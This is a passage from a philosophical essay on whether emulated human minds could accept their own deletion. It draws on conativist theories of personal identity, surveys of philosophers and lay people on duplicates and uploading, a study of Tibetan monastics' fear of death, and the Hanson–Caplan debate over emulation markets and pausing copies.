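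In *Diachronic Self-making*, Kovacs (2020) gives attitudes a smaller role. He considers an operation that separates someone's cerebrum, the thinking part of the brain, from a body that stays alive in a vegetative state. Before the operation, there are two overlapping things. "Thinker" will go with the cerebrum, and "Breather" will stay with the body. Nobody's attitudes affect what either of them can survive. The patient's beliefs about herself determine only which one she refers to when she thinks "I". On this view, a calm copy could live on in the worker only if something already included both the copy's hour and the worker's afternoon, and that thing was a reasonable candidate for being a person.

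### Deep dispositions and choices

Mark Johnston once held that a person's attitudes towards the future, ones that run deeper than her beliefs, determine which future bodies will be hers. This was the position of his 2010 book *Surviving Death*, which he summarises in *Surviving Death, Again* (Johnston 2024). He called such persons protean, after Proteus, the shape-changing Greek god. On this view, a good enough person, who cared about everyone's future as she cares about her own, could live on in "the onward rush of humankind".

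This is hard for a copy to achieve. Suppose it sincerely says at 9:30 that the worker's afternoon will be its own, but worries no more about her toothache than about a colleague's. It has accepted a theory but lacks the disposition, so it won't live on in her. A copy that dreaded her toothache as its own might live on in her, even if it had never read any philosophy.

Johnston has since given up the view, partly because of personites, his name for the shorter series of stages within a person's life. If a person is just a series of connected stages, her life also contains many personites that think and feel much as she does. Punishing her for a crime would also punish some personites that did nothing wrong. He now thinks that each of us is an "embodied will", and that its persistence is a further fact beyond any bodily or psychological connections.

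Schwitzgebel is more willing to leave the matter to choice. In an essay on voluntarism about personal identity in *Jerks, Zombie Robots, and Other Philosophical Misadventures*, he tells the reader that lightning killed somebody in a swamp last week, that an exact duplicate formed by chance from the mud, and that the reader is the duplicate. He suggests that the reader could correctly decide either that she is a week old or that she is as old as she always thought.

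He gives two reasons. The first is that he would be desperate to know how a die had landed if a six meant he would be shot tomorrow, but he feels no such urgency about whether he would survive teleportation, and it seems to him that he can partly choose how to think about it. The second is that the concept of a person developed in a world without duplicates. Similarly, if golf balls began to split and merge, the rules of golf might not determine who had won, and the players would have to decide.

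Schwitzgebel allows such choices only in unclear cases. He couldn't, for example, become a coffee mug by asking someone to put one on his grave with a sign saying that it is him. But he counts division as unclear, and suggests that the outcome might depend on the attitudes that the minds before and after the split take towards each other. The 9:00 fork fits this description well. The 10:00 deletion is harder, because the copy would have to choose to be the worker, who split off from it an hour ago. That may still be unclear enough for a choice, but if the two had lived apart for ten years, choosing to be the worker would look more like choosing to be the mug.

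### The copy that objects at 9:59

Suppose at 9:00 the worker thinks of being deleted as forgetting an hour. She sincerely expects to be at lunch by 12:30 whatever happens to the copy. The copy starts out with the same attitude. At 9:40, while checking the contract, it has an idea for a novel and realises that the worker will never have had it. By 9:59 it no longer looks forward to her lunch and is asking the employer not to delete it.

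If the worker's attitude at 9:00 decides the matter, the copy will live on in her and is mistaken about what will happen to it. But the view was attractive because it let people's own concerns determine what they survive, and the copy no longer has the concern that would let it survive deletion. Under a rule Miller mentions, survival depends on the person's attitudes just before the event, so the copy dies at 10:00. Oddly, the copy's fear of dying is then part of what makes the deletion a death. It would have lived on in the worker if it had stayed calm, so an employer who gave it a sedative at 9:58 could claim to have saved its life.

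The community might disagree with the copy, paying the worker for the copy's hour and holding her to any promises it made. Schwitzgebel thinks a society could settle unclear cases this way, since it needs to know whom to punish and whose pension to pay. But Braddon-Mitchell and Miller would give more weight to the copy's view, because these social practices haven't changed how it feels about its own future.

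On Johnston's earlier view, we would need to know how deep the change went. Suppose the employer starts a hundred copies from the 9:00 file, each with a different contract, and ninety-five of them beg to be spared. That would be good evidence that the worker's calm was shallow and that she was wrong about what she could survive. If only five objected, their fear might be a passing panic that left their deeper concerns unchanged, in which case they would survive the event they were begging the employer to prevent.

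Braddon-Mitchell and West, in *Temporal phase pluralism*, don't have to choose between earlier and later attitudes, because they allow one sequence of stages to make up several persons. On this approach, the worker's attitude at 9:00 picks out a person whose life includes both the copy's hour and the worker's afternoon. The copy's attitude at 9:59 picks out another person, who shared the worker's life until 9:00 and will end at 10:00. Miller suggests that "I" refers definitely to one person only if that person has the same attitudes about survival throughout. Neither person here does, because each life includes the change of mind. When the copy says "I am about to die", "I" could refer to either person, only one of whom is about to die.

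This seems to make the number of people in the room at 9:00 depend on what the copy thinks at 9:40. Johnston objects to any account with this consequence because he thinks the facts up to a given time should settle how many people exist then. He directs the objection at Kovacs, among others, and considers it a reason to reject Lewis's claim that two people are already present before a fork.

*Asymmetric personal identity* (Sider 2018) separates looking forward from looking back, so that a later person might have been me even though I will not be her. A worker could then be right that she would never wake up as the copy, and the copy could also be right that it used to be her. But at 9:59 the copy wants to know whether it should resist, not who it used to be, and hearing that it is part of two persons, one of whom will be fine, gives it little guidance. Whether its agreement at 9:00 entitles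 the employer to go ahead is a separate moral question.

### Whether concern follows the facts

Most people would say that a woman dreads tomorrow's torture because she will be the one who feels it. If so, her concern depends on the facts about survival and doesn't create them. Otsuka (2017) holds in *Personal Identity, Substantial Change, and the Significance of Becoming* that it is rational to anticipate the experiences of someone produced by your own division, but not those of a replica. If he is right, a community that anticipated its replicas' experiences could be mistaken, and growing up with the practice would only make the mistake harder to notice.

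In *Conativism about Personal Identity*, Braddon-Mitchell and Miller reply with the example of Martha, who thinks she would survive teletransportation, and Phyllida, who thinks she herself would not. They agree about everything the machine does and about what "survival" means in English, and both think there are no souls. No discovery would end their dispute, and it is hard to see what fact they could be disagreeing about. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller conclude that the women differ only in their basic desires and that each can be right about herself.

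This is a good argument against someone who already agrees with Parfit that there is no further fact, but it won't persuade Johnston, who now thinks there is one. A follower of Parfit could also accept everything said about the two women and deny that either is right, because they may just want different things. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller answer that if survival were separate from what people care about, someone could learn that she will survive and still wonder why that should matter to her, but Parfit thinks we are in that very situation.

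Trenton Merricks, a critic quoted in the 2004 paper, remarks that nobody fears "death by paradigm shift". He argues that wherever there is a fully developed, conscious human organism, someone like you or me exists, whatever the conventions are. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller reply that whether this is true depends on what "like you or me" means. They think a conscious human being who cared about no future at all would be like us in many ways but would not be a person.

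That reply has a troubling consequence for short-lived copies. Suppose trainers produced a copy that cared about nothing after the current moment, including its own future and the worker's. It might not count as a person, in which case deleting it would not kill a person. The copy could still feel pleasure or suffer during its hour of existence, so anyone who accepts this account needs another reason to object to how such copies are made and used.

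### Changing an attitude to order

If attitudes help to determine survival, people could try to survive by changing their attitudes. In Miller's example, you arrive in a world where everyone is beheaded at a certain age and expects to live on as an eagle-like creature. The locals look forward to the creature's experiences and grant it new rights and responsibilities. You are sure that losing your head would kill you, and your turn is coming. Then you learn of a herb that would make you feel as the locals do, but it seems absurd that eating it could save you.

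Miller considers four replies:

- You would survive, and this seems absurd only because we don't share the locals' practices.
- The locals survive, but the herb would change you so much that you wouldn't survive eating it.
- Nobody survives, because truly anticipating an experience involves expecting that whoever has it will remember some of your life.
- Nobody survives, because survival requires psychological continuity as well as the right attitudes.

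She rejects the first because it would mean that people with the right attitudes could never be wrong about their own survival. The second partly shares this problem. She thinks either of the last two is adequate.

Those two replies rule out the eagles, but they leave it unclear whether the one-hour copy survives. When the worker sits down to lunch, she will remember the life that she and the copy shared before 9:00, but nothing of the copy's hour. A calm copy can anticipate her lunch and live on in her if anticipation requires only that the later mind remember some of one's past, but not if the later mind must also remember one's present. The fourth reply depends on whether siblings have Parfit's relation R to each other, which is disputed. So to protect the view from manipulated attitudes, Miller has to rely on facts about memory that don't settle whether the copy survives.

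The herb is a good comparison for Shulman's trainers, who could alter a mind until it was willing to end, but a less apt one for Hanson's market, which multiplies minds that are already willing. The locals in Miller's story also grew up with their attitudes. If the objection is only that a mind shouldn't acquire its attitudes through tampering, it doesn't apply to a lineage that has always felt this way. But if some beings can't be one's future self whatever one feels about them, how the feeling arose doesn't matter.

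### What attitudes leave unchanged

No convention can determine whether the copy feels a pain at 9:50. If everyone agreed that the pain belonged to the worker, she would still feel nothing and the copy would still be hurt. Supporters of the view can accept this. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller say that similarity and causal connection hold between minds regardless of what anyone wants, and that desires settle only which of these relations makes two minds the same person.

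But then accepting deletion changes less than it seems to. The same experiences take place after 10:00 whether the lineage is calm or frightened. The worker has her lunch, nobody remembers the copy's hour, and nobody writes the novel. We may be entitled to say that the calm copy survived, but someone who objects to deletion because it takes away forty good years can still object. Those who objected only because they thought the copy and the worker were different people have the most reason to reconsider.

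A calm lineage would still have advantages. Its copies wouldn't spend their last minutes in terror, and its members could keep one another's promises without resentment.

### Minds without human practices

An emulation would begin with attitudes inherited from a human life. In *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, Shanahan (2025) asks what selfhood could mean for chatbots like those companies were running in early 2024, which never had a human life. In such a chatbot's output, "I" might refer to the trained model, the running process, the instance serving one user, or a single conversation. Shanahan doesn't think we have to choose one. "I am still learning" makes sense only if "I" refers to something larger than the conversation, while "when I said I was happy, I was speaking figuratively" has to be about the conversation.

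He points out that a conversation can easily be copied, edited, merged with another or restored to an earlier version, all of which would be an affront to a human self. He thinks none of the candidates holds up as a lasting self, and that the best we can hope for is an agreed way of talking about such systems, which people would reach by living with them and better understanding how they work. He doesn't claim that they are conscious, and he says his account aims for poetic rather than literal truth.

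Software could do all the same things to an emulation's file, but that doesn't make the emulation's identity equally open to agreement. The worker remembers a childhood, fears the dentist and has plans for next year, so she already has the practices that Braddon-Mitchell and Miller think help make someone a person. It is harder to say what practices would develop in a lineage that had forked for many generations and whose members no longer knew anyone with only one past and one future.

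## What people believe now, and whether argument changes it

Researchers have asked people about teletransporters, uploads and duplicates, though nobody can yet ask an emulation how it feels about being copied. A few researchers have also tested whether people who change their minds about the self become less afraid of losing it.

### Philosophers on teletransporters and uploads

In the autumn of 2020, Bourget and Chalmers surveyed academic philosophers (*Philosophers on Philosophy*, 2023). They invited 7,685 people, and 1,785 (23 percent) completed the survey. One question was whether a person survives a teletransporter that rebuilds her from new matter. Of those who answered, 35 percent accepted or leaned towards survival, 40 percent accepted or leaned towards death, and the rest gave other answers.

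Philosophers were more pessimistic about uploading than about the teletransporter. Asked whether someone survives if a digital emulation replaces her brain, 28 percent chose survival and 54 percent chose death. Among those who picked a side, 47 percent thought the teletransporter's passenger survives and 34 percent thought the uploaded person does. A random sixth of the respondents had to answer the uploading question, and the others could volunteer to. Volunteers might have unusual views, but the random sixth gave nearly the same answers as the whole group.

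Some of the extra pessimism about uploading may come from doubts about consciousness. The teletransporter builds a living human brain, while the upload runs on a computer, and only 39 percent of respondents accepted that some future AI systems will be conscious. Those who accepted it were more likely to think that uploading is survival. The survey doesn't show whether philosophers who chose "death" for uploading thought that the upload wouldn't be conscious or that it would be conscious but a different person. Still, answers about the teletransporter and uploading usually went together. The correlation between choosing survival in one case and choosing it in the other was 0.65, where 1 would be a perfect match.

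Many philosophers hold a psychological view of personal identity, as Parfit did, but don't accept that a person would survive uploading. About 44 percent of those surveyed favoured a psychological view, compared with 19 percent for a biological view and 15 percent for a further-fact view, but only 28 percent accepted survival by uploading. Those who hold a psychological view but don't accept survival by uploading might think that psychological continuity needs the right kind of cause, such as the same brain.

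Bourget and Chalmers also asked the teletransporter question in 2009, so we can see how answers changed over eleven more years of argument. They compared similar departments in both years and also tracked the philosophers who took part both times. The figures below count people who skipped the question under "other", so they differ slightly from those above.

| Teletransporter answers | Survival | Death | Other |
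|---|---|---|---|
| Comparable departments, 2009 | 36.2% | 31.1% | 32.7% |
| Comparable departments, 2020 | 36.0% | 34.3% | 29.7% |
| Same people, 2009 | 39.5% | 32.9% | 27.6% |
| Same people, 2020 | 35.9% | 33.8% | 30.3% |

Philosophers were split in 2009 on whether a person survives as a duplicate, and they were still split in 2020. Among those who answered in both years, there was a small shift away from saying the person survives. By contrast, nearly 80 percent of philosophers agree that there is an external world and that we can know about it.

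Specialists don't agree either. Among those who picked a side, 39 percent of philosophers of mind thought uploading preserves the person, compared with 32 percent of other philosophers. But metaphysicians, who also study personal identity, were less likely than other philosophers to hold a psychological view. Bourget and Chalmers list no significant difference between specialists and others on the teletransporter. Where specialists do differ from other philosophers, their studies may not be the reason, because people choose specialties partly for the views they already hold.

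We can't tell from these totals how many individuals changed their minds. If good arguments on each side converted equal numbers of people, the percentages would stay the same. Bourget and Chalmers say that most of the shifts among people who took both surveys were below 2 percentage points, which fits the common impression that philosophers rarely change their views. They also tested whether having just thought about theories of personal identity changed philosophers' answers to the teletransporter question, and found no significant effect.

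The survey also shows that people differ in how much they want to go on living. Among the philosophers who had to answer the question, 37 percent would choose immortality and 44 percent would not. Someone who would turn down immortality may still object strongly to dying this afternoon, but her willingness to die one day doesn't depend on a theory of identity.

Neither question was about the one-hour copy, which has no successor, unlike the teletransporter's passenger. A philosopher could think the passenger survives and still think that deleting a copy kills someone. One who thinks the passenger dies could still be willing to press the button, if she agrees with Parfit that identity isn't what matters.

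### What other people say about duplicates

Most people's views about personal identity depend a good deal on the question they are asked. *How Many of Us are There?*, by Tierney, Howard and colleagues, describes two surveys by the philosophers Shaun Nichols and Michael Bruno. In the first, they asked people what a future person would need to be them. More than 70 percent mentioned psychological features such as memory or personality, and more than 80 percent denied that someone with none of their memories could be them. In the second, they described an operation that would permanently remove all of a person's thoughts, memories and personality traits, followed by a series of painful injections. People overwhelmingly agreed with the sentence "you will feel the pain".

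Bernard Williams drew out these opposite intuitions with his two versions of the body-swapping story. Tierney and colleagues conclude that people have at least two ideas of the self and use them for different purposes. In one, the self is a collection of traits, and in another, it is whoever will have the experience. *Folk concepts of person and identity*, a reply to Nichols and Bruno, gives new evidence that ordinary people don't think psychological continuity is necessary for remaining the same person. It also raises doubts about whether such surveys can distinguish being one and the same person from being exactly alike.

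That doubt is especially serious when there are two candidates for being the original person. In a series of experiments that Weaver and Turri report in *Personal identity and persisting as many* (2018), people consistently judged that the same person was in two places at once, which many philosophers treat as impossible. But English speakers use "same person" loosely. We say that a friend isn't the same person since her divorce without meaning that someone has replaced her. *one but not the same* (2022) argues that these different uses call into question what recent experiments on identity show.

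*Is personal identity intransitive?* challenges the finding more directly. In its experiments, most participants stopped counting both people as the original when they had any reason to favour one. The 9:00 fork may give such a reason, because the employer starts the copy from a file while the worker carries on with her day. If so, respondents who would accept two perfectly matched successors as the original might still say that the worker is the original and the copy is somebody new.

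Woike, Collard and Hood (2020), in *Putting your money where your self is*, gave 1,525 people stories in which an accident splits a person in two. The two differ in how much of the original's memories, personality, body, social relationships and possessions they keep. Participants divided compensation money between them in the first study and settled their rival claims to an inheritance in the second. Participants also said who the original person was. Most relied mainly on memory and personality but gave some weight to the body and social ties, and many said both people were the original.

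Giving each successor a share of the money doesn't commit a participant to a view about survival. She might divide an inheritance because both people need somewhere to live, as she might between twins. But the results suggest that many people would think a copy with the worker's memories and character has a claim on her life. Colleagues who think of the copy as the worker may want to protect it, or they may think that nothing is lost when it ends because the worker is still at her desk.

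Attachment to originals starts early. Hood and Bloom (2008), in *Children Prefer Certain Individuals over Perfect Duplicates*, used a conjuring trick to convince young children that a machine could copy objects. The children were less willing to accept a copy of a blanket or soft toy they were attached to than a copy of a toy they merely liked. They also often valued something that had belonged to Queen Elizabeth II above an identical copy. Goldwater's painter feels the same way about a canvas. The study shows that people can care about a particular object, not just its qualities, but it doesn't address copies of people, who could have their own views about whether they are the original.

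Laakasuo and colleagues (2018) studied attitudes to uploading itself in *What Makes People Approve or Condemn Mind Upload Technology?* People familiar with science fiction approved more, and those who cared most about purity or were most prone to sexual disgust approved less. People who were more anxious about death also approved more, perhaps because they saw uploading as a way to avoid it. If so, their approval is a poor reason to expect them to be calm about deletion. Familiarity with science fiction might make the idea less alarming, or people who like the idea might just read more science fiction.

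### A paragraph about how much people change

Researchers can test whether a belief about the self affects other attitudes by trying to change the belief. The psychologists Daniel Bartels and Oleg Urminsky had some people read a short passage saying that a person's core identity changes radically around the time of leaving college, while others read that it stays remarkably stable. The first group expected to have less in common with their future selves and were more likely to choose a small reward now over a larger one later. In follow-up work, people who had read that identity changes also gave more of their future money to charity. Both choices make sense if people who feel less connected to their future selves see less reason to put those selves ahead of their present selves or other people.

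Tierney and colleagues used the same method to study blame and fear. In one experiment, 182 paid online participants imagined they had cheated on an exam either a week or a year ago. Those who had read that people change a lot thought they deserved less punishment if the cheating was a year ago, but the passage made no difference if it was a week ago. In the other experiment, 132 people imagined they needed a root canal in a week or in a year. They were more anxious about the earlier appointment, but the passage had no detectable effect on their anxiety.

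Tierney and colleagues attribute this to how people imagine the future. Someone who pictures herself in the dentist's chair sees the lamp and hears the drill, but doesn't ask whether she will still have the same ambitions. For questions about blame and money, she uses a different kind of memory, which holds her knowledge of her own traits.

If that is right, the copy might agree at 9:55 with everything Parfit wrote and still be unable to picture 10:00 calmly. But the experiment is weak evidence for that conclusion. With only 132 people in four groups, it could easily have missed a small effect. The participants only imagined the appointment, and the passage they read was about gradual change in one life, which is very different from Parfit's claim that identity isn't what matters. The passage was also just a paragraph long, and could not be expected to undo a lifelong habit of looking after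 oneself.

### Parfit's consolation and the monks

Parfit spent years on the question and reported that changing his mind changed how he felt. While he believed that his existence was a deep further fact, he felt imprisoned in himself, as if he were moving ever faster through a glass tunnel with darkness at the end. When he gave up the belief, the walls disappeared. Other people seemed closer, he cared less about the rest of his own life, and his death seemed less bad. Death would break the direct links between his present experiences and future ones, but other links would remain, such as other people's memories of him and thoughts that his work had influenced.

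This is one person's account of himself. Parfit might have become calmer as he grew older, or been drawn to the view because he already felt less separate from other people. To find out whether the belief generally has this effect, we would want a large group of people who hold a similar view and have studied it seriously.

Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues (2018), in *Death and the Self*, found such a group in the Tibetan Buddhist monasteries of southern India. Buddhist teachers there hold that no self lasts from one moment to the next, and that people fear death because they wrongly believe they have one. The researchers compared the monastics with lay Tibetans, Buddhists in Bhutan, Hindus in India, and Christian and nonreligious Americans. They also asked thirty senior Buddhist scholars to answer some of the questions as a good Buddhist should.

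The researchers first checked that the monastics really do deny the self. They asked 520 people to rate how much they would have in common with themselves in a week, a year and five years, with 100 meaning exactly the same. The monastics averaged 6, and all of them gave zero for five years. They also rejected the idea of an unchanging core self almost as firmly as the scholars said they should. In a similar sample, 95 percent of the monastics said they used the absence of a lasting self as a reason not to fear death, while none of the American Christians did.

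Nearly 1,600 people then answered a questionnaire about what frightened them about dying a year from now. Four of its thirty-one items concerned the destruction of the self. On those items, the scholars averaged 2.2 on a scale from 1 to 7, which is what the researchers had expected of a good Buddhist. The monastics averaged 5.7, more than two points above every other group.

A separate experiment measured how much people would give up for someone else. Participants imagined they had six months to live and had one dose of a medicine that would give them six more. They could instead give the dose to a stranger with the same illness, who would gain anywhere from one month to more than five years. Among the monastics, 72 percent said they would keep the medicine even if it would give the stranger more than five extra years. No more than about a third of any other group said the same.

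| Group | Connection to future self (0–100) | Belief in a core self (1–7) | Fear of losing the self (1–7) | Would never give the medicine away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 6 | 1.7 | 5.7 | 72% |
| Lay Tibetans | 49 | 3.1 | 3.0 | No data |
| Bhutanese Buddhists | 52 | 3.0 | 3.6 | No data |
| Indian Hindus | 57 | 5.4 | 3.3 | 34% |
| American Christians | 79 (all Americans) | 5.5 (all Americans) | 3.1 | 26% |
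| Nonreligious Americans | 79 (all Americans) | 5.5 (all Americans) | 3.3 | 31% |

The researchers had predicted the opposite of both results. They overstate the first in their summary, where they write that the monastics feared death more than any other group did. The monastics scored about the same as most other groups on the full questionnaire, which also covers worries about family, punishment in the next life and unfulfilled plans. Their fear was unusually high only for the loss of the self, the fear that the doctrine should remove.

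### What the monks' fear could mean

The monastics agree that there is no lasting self more uniformly than philosophers agree on any theory of identity, and they say they use this belief to make death less frightening. Yet they were not the calmest people in the study about death. The belief alone is therefore not enough to reduce the fear, and Parfit's experience is a poor guide to what would happen if many people came to share his view.

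But the study doesn't show that Parfit was wrong about himself. He compared his feelings before and after he changed his mind, while Nichols and colleagues compared different people at one time. The monastics might have been even more afraid without the doctrine. People who are troubled by death may be more likely to enter or stay in a monastery, and monastic life may make people think about death more. Researchers would have to follow the same people from before their training until years afterwards to separate these possibilities.

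The study also doesn't show that the doctrine causes fear. The lay Tibetans and the Bhutanese also tended to deny that there is a core self, though less firmly, and they were no more afraid of losing the self than Hindus or Americans were. If the belief itself were frightening, we would expect some sign of it in these groups. Something else about the monastics' lives could explain their greater fear.

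The researchers suspect that the monastics believe the doctrine without having absorbed it. Like everyone else, they remember their childhoods and imagine next year from the inside, which gives them a strong sense of lasting through time. The researchers cite the life story of Milarepa, a revered Tibetan teacher, who describes his overwhelming grief on finding his mother's bones as something that happened to him. Buddhist philosophers have long distinguished a belief in the self that comes from bad philosophy, which argument can remove, from an inborn attachment to the self, which only long meditation can weaken. None of the monastics in the study were long-term meditators, so it didn't test whether meditation weakens that attachment.

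This would explain why the monastics are as afraid as other people, but not why they are more afraid. The researchers suggest that the doctrine can't remove the feeling of being the same person from birth to death, but may remove the belief that this person continues into another life. A Christian or a Hindu expects her soul to carry on, while a monastic who feels like a lasting self but has learned that nothing lasting passes into the next life expects that self to end. The monastics believed in life after death as much as the other religious groups did, so if this explanation is right, they must doubt that they themselves will be the ones living it.

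The result of the medicine experiment has other possible explanations. The choice was hypothetical, and the monastics may have been more honest about what they would do, although the researchers see no reason to think that three other groups were all less honest. The monastics may also have thought that a monk's life would do more good than a stranger's. Buddhists also regard a human life as a rare opportunity for spiritual progress, which could make six more months especially valuable to someone who has devoted his life to it. That might also explain some of the fear.

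Differences in method could have contributed, since the Americans answered online in English, while the others filled in paper forms in Tibetan, Hindi or Dzongkha, the language of Bhutan. Independent translators checked the forms, but a phrase like "destruction of the self" may have a special meaning for someone who has studied the self for years. A general habit of choosing extreme answers can't be the whole explanation, because the monastics' scores on the full fear questionnaire were ordinary. In a related article, Garfield, Nichols and colleagues describe Buddhist culture's effects on attitudes to the self and death as often significant but not always expected. The same four researchers wrote both papers, so the second isn't independent confirmation. Both papers also concern Tibetan Buddhism, and monks in other traditions might answer differently.

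The monastics also differ from Parfit, who thinks that his links to next week's self are strong and worth caring about. They reported almost no connection even to the near future. Their situation differs from an emulation's too, because the questionnaire was about an ordinary death, after which nobody would remember the monk's life from the inside, whereas the one-hour copy would leave behind a worker who remembers everything up to 9:00. A monk who dreads dying next year might be quite untroubled by ending as such a copy, or might dread that just as much.

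### People who say that argument moved them

Some people other than Parfit say that thinking about identity changed how they feel about death. In an online discussion, one person recalled being upset as a teenager that the self might not survive a night's sleep. After reading thought experiments about identity and taking up meditation, they stopped believing in a continuous self and so stopped worrying about losing it. But they would still expect to be terrified in a burning building.

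The essay that started the discussion describes a more limited change. Thought experiments about duplicates persuaded its writer that if two identical copies existed, there would be no fact about which was the real one. The writer had been very afraid of death as a child, but that fear had eased mostly because of excitement about the future and a wish to help bring it about, not because of the thought experiments. The writer would also still strongly prefer an upload that left the original brain intact, because of an unsolved puzzle about what to expect when many copies of oneself will exist.

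We can't tell from such accounts how often argument works, because people who read the same books and felt no different usually don't write about it. It is also hard to separate the effect of philosophy from the effects of meditation, therapy and getting older. Another participant in the discussion, who had also become much less fearful over the years, attributed much of the change to age.

Even Parfit didn't always feel the way he thought he should. He compared himself to someone looking down from a window at the top of a skyscraper, who knows he is safe but is afraid anyway. He expected to feel the same irrational fear if he were about to press the teletransporter's button, and he thought he would probably never lose his doubts completely. That fits what Nichols and colleagues suspect about the monastics. But Parfit, at his desk, found the belief comforting, while the monastics apparently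 don't, although they say they rely on it.

If argument does change someone's attitude, it could do so in two ways. She might learn that her fear was based on a mistake, like a child who stops fearing the dark after looking under the bed. Or her values might change, so that she no longer minds something even though she was never wrong about it. Her survey answer would be the same in both cases.

### Nobody has been copied

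All of this evidence comes from people who don't expect to be copied. When they say what they would think about a duplicate, they are predicting their reactions to something that has never happened to anyone. People often predict their feelings badly even about ordinary events such as moving house.

The timing of the question would matter too, because a worker who is calm just before being copied may have a copy that objects an hour later, just before being deleted. The copy's answer matters most for whether emulations could accept deletion. Surveys in which outsiders decide which of two people is the original, or how to divide an inheritance between them, don't put respondents in the copy's position.

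Researchers could get a little closer to the copy's situation by studying patients who are about to have a sedative that stops them from forming memories. They could ask the patients beforehand whether they mind losing the next hour, then ask again during that hour to see whether those who were calm about forgetting it remain as calm. But those patients, unlike the copy, would expect to wake up afterwards.

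## Whether competition would in fact produce acceptance

Hanson's forecast starts with a few minds that are willing to be ended and a market that copies them faster than the rest. It doesn't depend on arguments making anyone calmer about ending. But this willingness spreads only if it saves somebody money and the people who choose which minds to copy want it. Deleting a mind also has to be worth more to them than pausing it. Governments have to leave the market alone, and emulations have to arrive while employers still need minds like ours.

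### How much willingness a market needs

Shulman expects superorganisms to win because their members would die for a shared aim. Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Overcoming Bias, that a market can get most of the same benefits with much less devotion. Families and firms share values more closely than nations do, and he takes this as a sign that keeping a large group to one set of values is hard. The parts of a big system adapt to local conditions, which may shift their values. He also doubts that sharing values helps as much as Shulman thinks, since people who want the same thing can still coordinate badly.

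Constantly resetting copies has its own drawback. If one copy of the worker spends a year on shipping contracts and another spends it on divorces, there may be no easy way to merge what they have learned into one mind. The lineage could start both jobs from a single all-purpose template, but this would probably be worse at each job than the specialist. Or it could keep two templates and let them grow apart, which Shulman's resets are supposed to prevent. Screening copies for loyalty may have a drawback too. Evolution has already fitted people to loyal teams, and Hanson suspects that selecting them for still more loyalty would make them less mentally agile.

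Hanson thinks property, contracts and trade would secure most of the gains that Shulman describes. Farmers who couldn't get enough food from their land have long faced starvation, and more efficient farmers often displaced them without anyone sacrificing themselves for a group. Emulations have an advantage over farmers because they can agree to the terms of a copy's life before the copy exists. The copy would start with certain resources, and its life would end when it could no longer pay to keep running. Hanson expects some selection for minds that accept such terms peacefully, but probably much less than it would take to produce loyal devotion.

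But a contract made at 9:00 doesn't settle how the copy behaves at 9:55. The employer controls the computer and can stop the copy even if the copy objects by then, but can't force it to work well until the end. Suppose a frightened copy spends the last five minutes of its hour pleading instead of checking clauses. A calm rival does sixty minutes of work in that hour and the frightened copy does fifty-five, so the calm one has a 9 percent advantage. If that advantage turned entirely into faster growth, calm minds would go from 1 percent of the population to half in about 53 rounds of copying. So Shulman is right that attitudes could matter even where contracts work, though the copy only needs to stay calm and doesn't have to be willing to die for its lineage.

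Shulman's argument is stronger where no court can enforce a contract. Hostile countries can't rely on property law to settle a war, and Shulman expects trained minds to be more tempting to steal than any software today, because labour makes up so much of a business's costs. Hanson answers the worry about theft by saying that lineages need protection from each other anyway, and that extending this protection to copies within a lineage takes little extra effort, but this doesn't address the problem of war. He also grants that copies of one intensely trained worker would find it a bit easier to cooperate, but he sees no reason why this should lead to much more cooperation on larger scales.

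### Owners who choose the minds

Hanson's willing workers sign their own contracts, but the economist Bryan Caplan thinks human owners would make the decisions. He argues that most people would not see emulations as human, so the law wouldn't protect them. Humans would choose which brains to copy, preferring docile people, and would set the conditions the copies wake up in. An owner could make a few dozen copies, give them life-or-death reasons to excel, and find out what they can do. The owner could then threaten every later copy with terrible pain if it did any worse. Caplan expects a large majority of emulations to be "effectively slaves with little human personality". He regards this as a splendid outcome for humans because he doesn't think the emulations would be conscious.

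In *Caplan Debate Status*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson answers the claim about who would be in control. He argues that because the first scans would destroy the brain, the first subjects must be volunteers who expect decent treatment, unless somebody kills them against their will. But this protects later copies only if the volunteers' expectations are correct. A volunteer can't supervise what happens to her file after her brain is gone, and Hanson expects most emulations to fear that their minds will be stolen and enslaved.

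*The Future of Slavery*, on Overcoming Bias, gives Hanson's economic reply. Owners in the past used pain mostly to force simple actions such as rowing a galley or picking cotton. Slaves with complex jobs usually had more freedom and could often keep some of what they earned, because their owners needed them to be attentive and inventive. Most emulations would have complex jobs, so Hanson expects that fully controlling them would be inefficient. Owning them would bring in little money anyway, since competition would push wages close to the cost of running a mind. Poor people in the past sometimes sold themselves into slavery to avoid starving, but an emulation short of money could run more slowly and stay free.

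Historical evidence of this kind needs careful handling. Hansen (2016), in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, objected that the review was too quick, and that some of its statements were wrong and others debatable. Hanson's estimate that slaves made up about 10 percent of the population of the American South is certainly too low, since they were about a third of the people in the slaveholding states in 1860. The history also differs from the case of digital minds because no past owner could test a worker by copying him.

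The two economists also disagree about docility. Caplan says in *Robin's Turing Test*, on Bet On It, that docile slaves are more profitable because owners don't have to spend anything on scaring them. Hanson replies in *My Caplan Turing Test* that docility could matter so much only if rebellions were frequent and expensive. Free workers would then have an advantage over rebellious slaves, and also over extremely docile ones, who would lack initiative. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, he adds that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots, and asks Caplan to name some who are.

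Hanson has the better argument about managers and inventors. Peter McCluskey, a reader of Caplan's post, pointed out that a human owner who checked on very fast emulations once a day would leave them alone for years of their own time. But Hanson also expects short-lived copies to do most of the work, often in tasks lasting an hour. An owner can define such a task precisely and compare different copies' results, so Caplan's methods suit it well. Hanson concedes that some jobs would probably suit full control, and that if the law allowed slavery, copies of one productive slave could fill a whole sector.

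Caplan's owners would have little reason to care whether a copy accepts its ending, as long as it obeys. Obedient copies might not even be calm. Hanson looked for research on docility and found that psychologists class it with passivity, which is most strongly associated with neuroticism, a tendency to be anxious and easily upset. An owner who bred for docility could end up with workers who are more afraid of deletion than average but don't dare say so.

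### Pausing instead of deleting

Even an owner with no sympathy for the copy might keep its file if storage cost almost nothing. Hanson says slow retirement is very cheap, and that emulations can afford to save an archive copy of themselves at least every five minutes of their own time. At that rate, the one-hour copy could save its state twelve times before 10:00, and keeping the last of these files would add very little to the cost.

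As Grace (2015) explains in *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, a mind that runs at half speed needs half as much computing power but just as much memory. Below some speed, memory is therefore the main cost, and slowing the mind further saves little. Hanson used figures collected by Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, to estimate that this speed is between a millionth and a hundred-trillionth of human speed. So even at the top of that range, holding a mind in memory costs about a millionth as much as running it at human speed.

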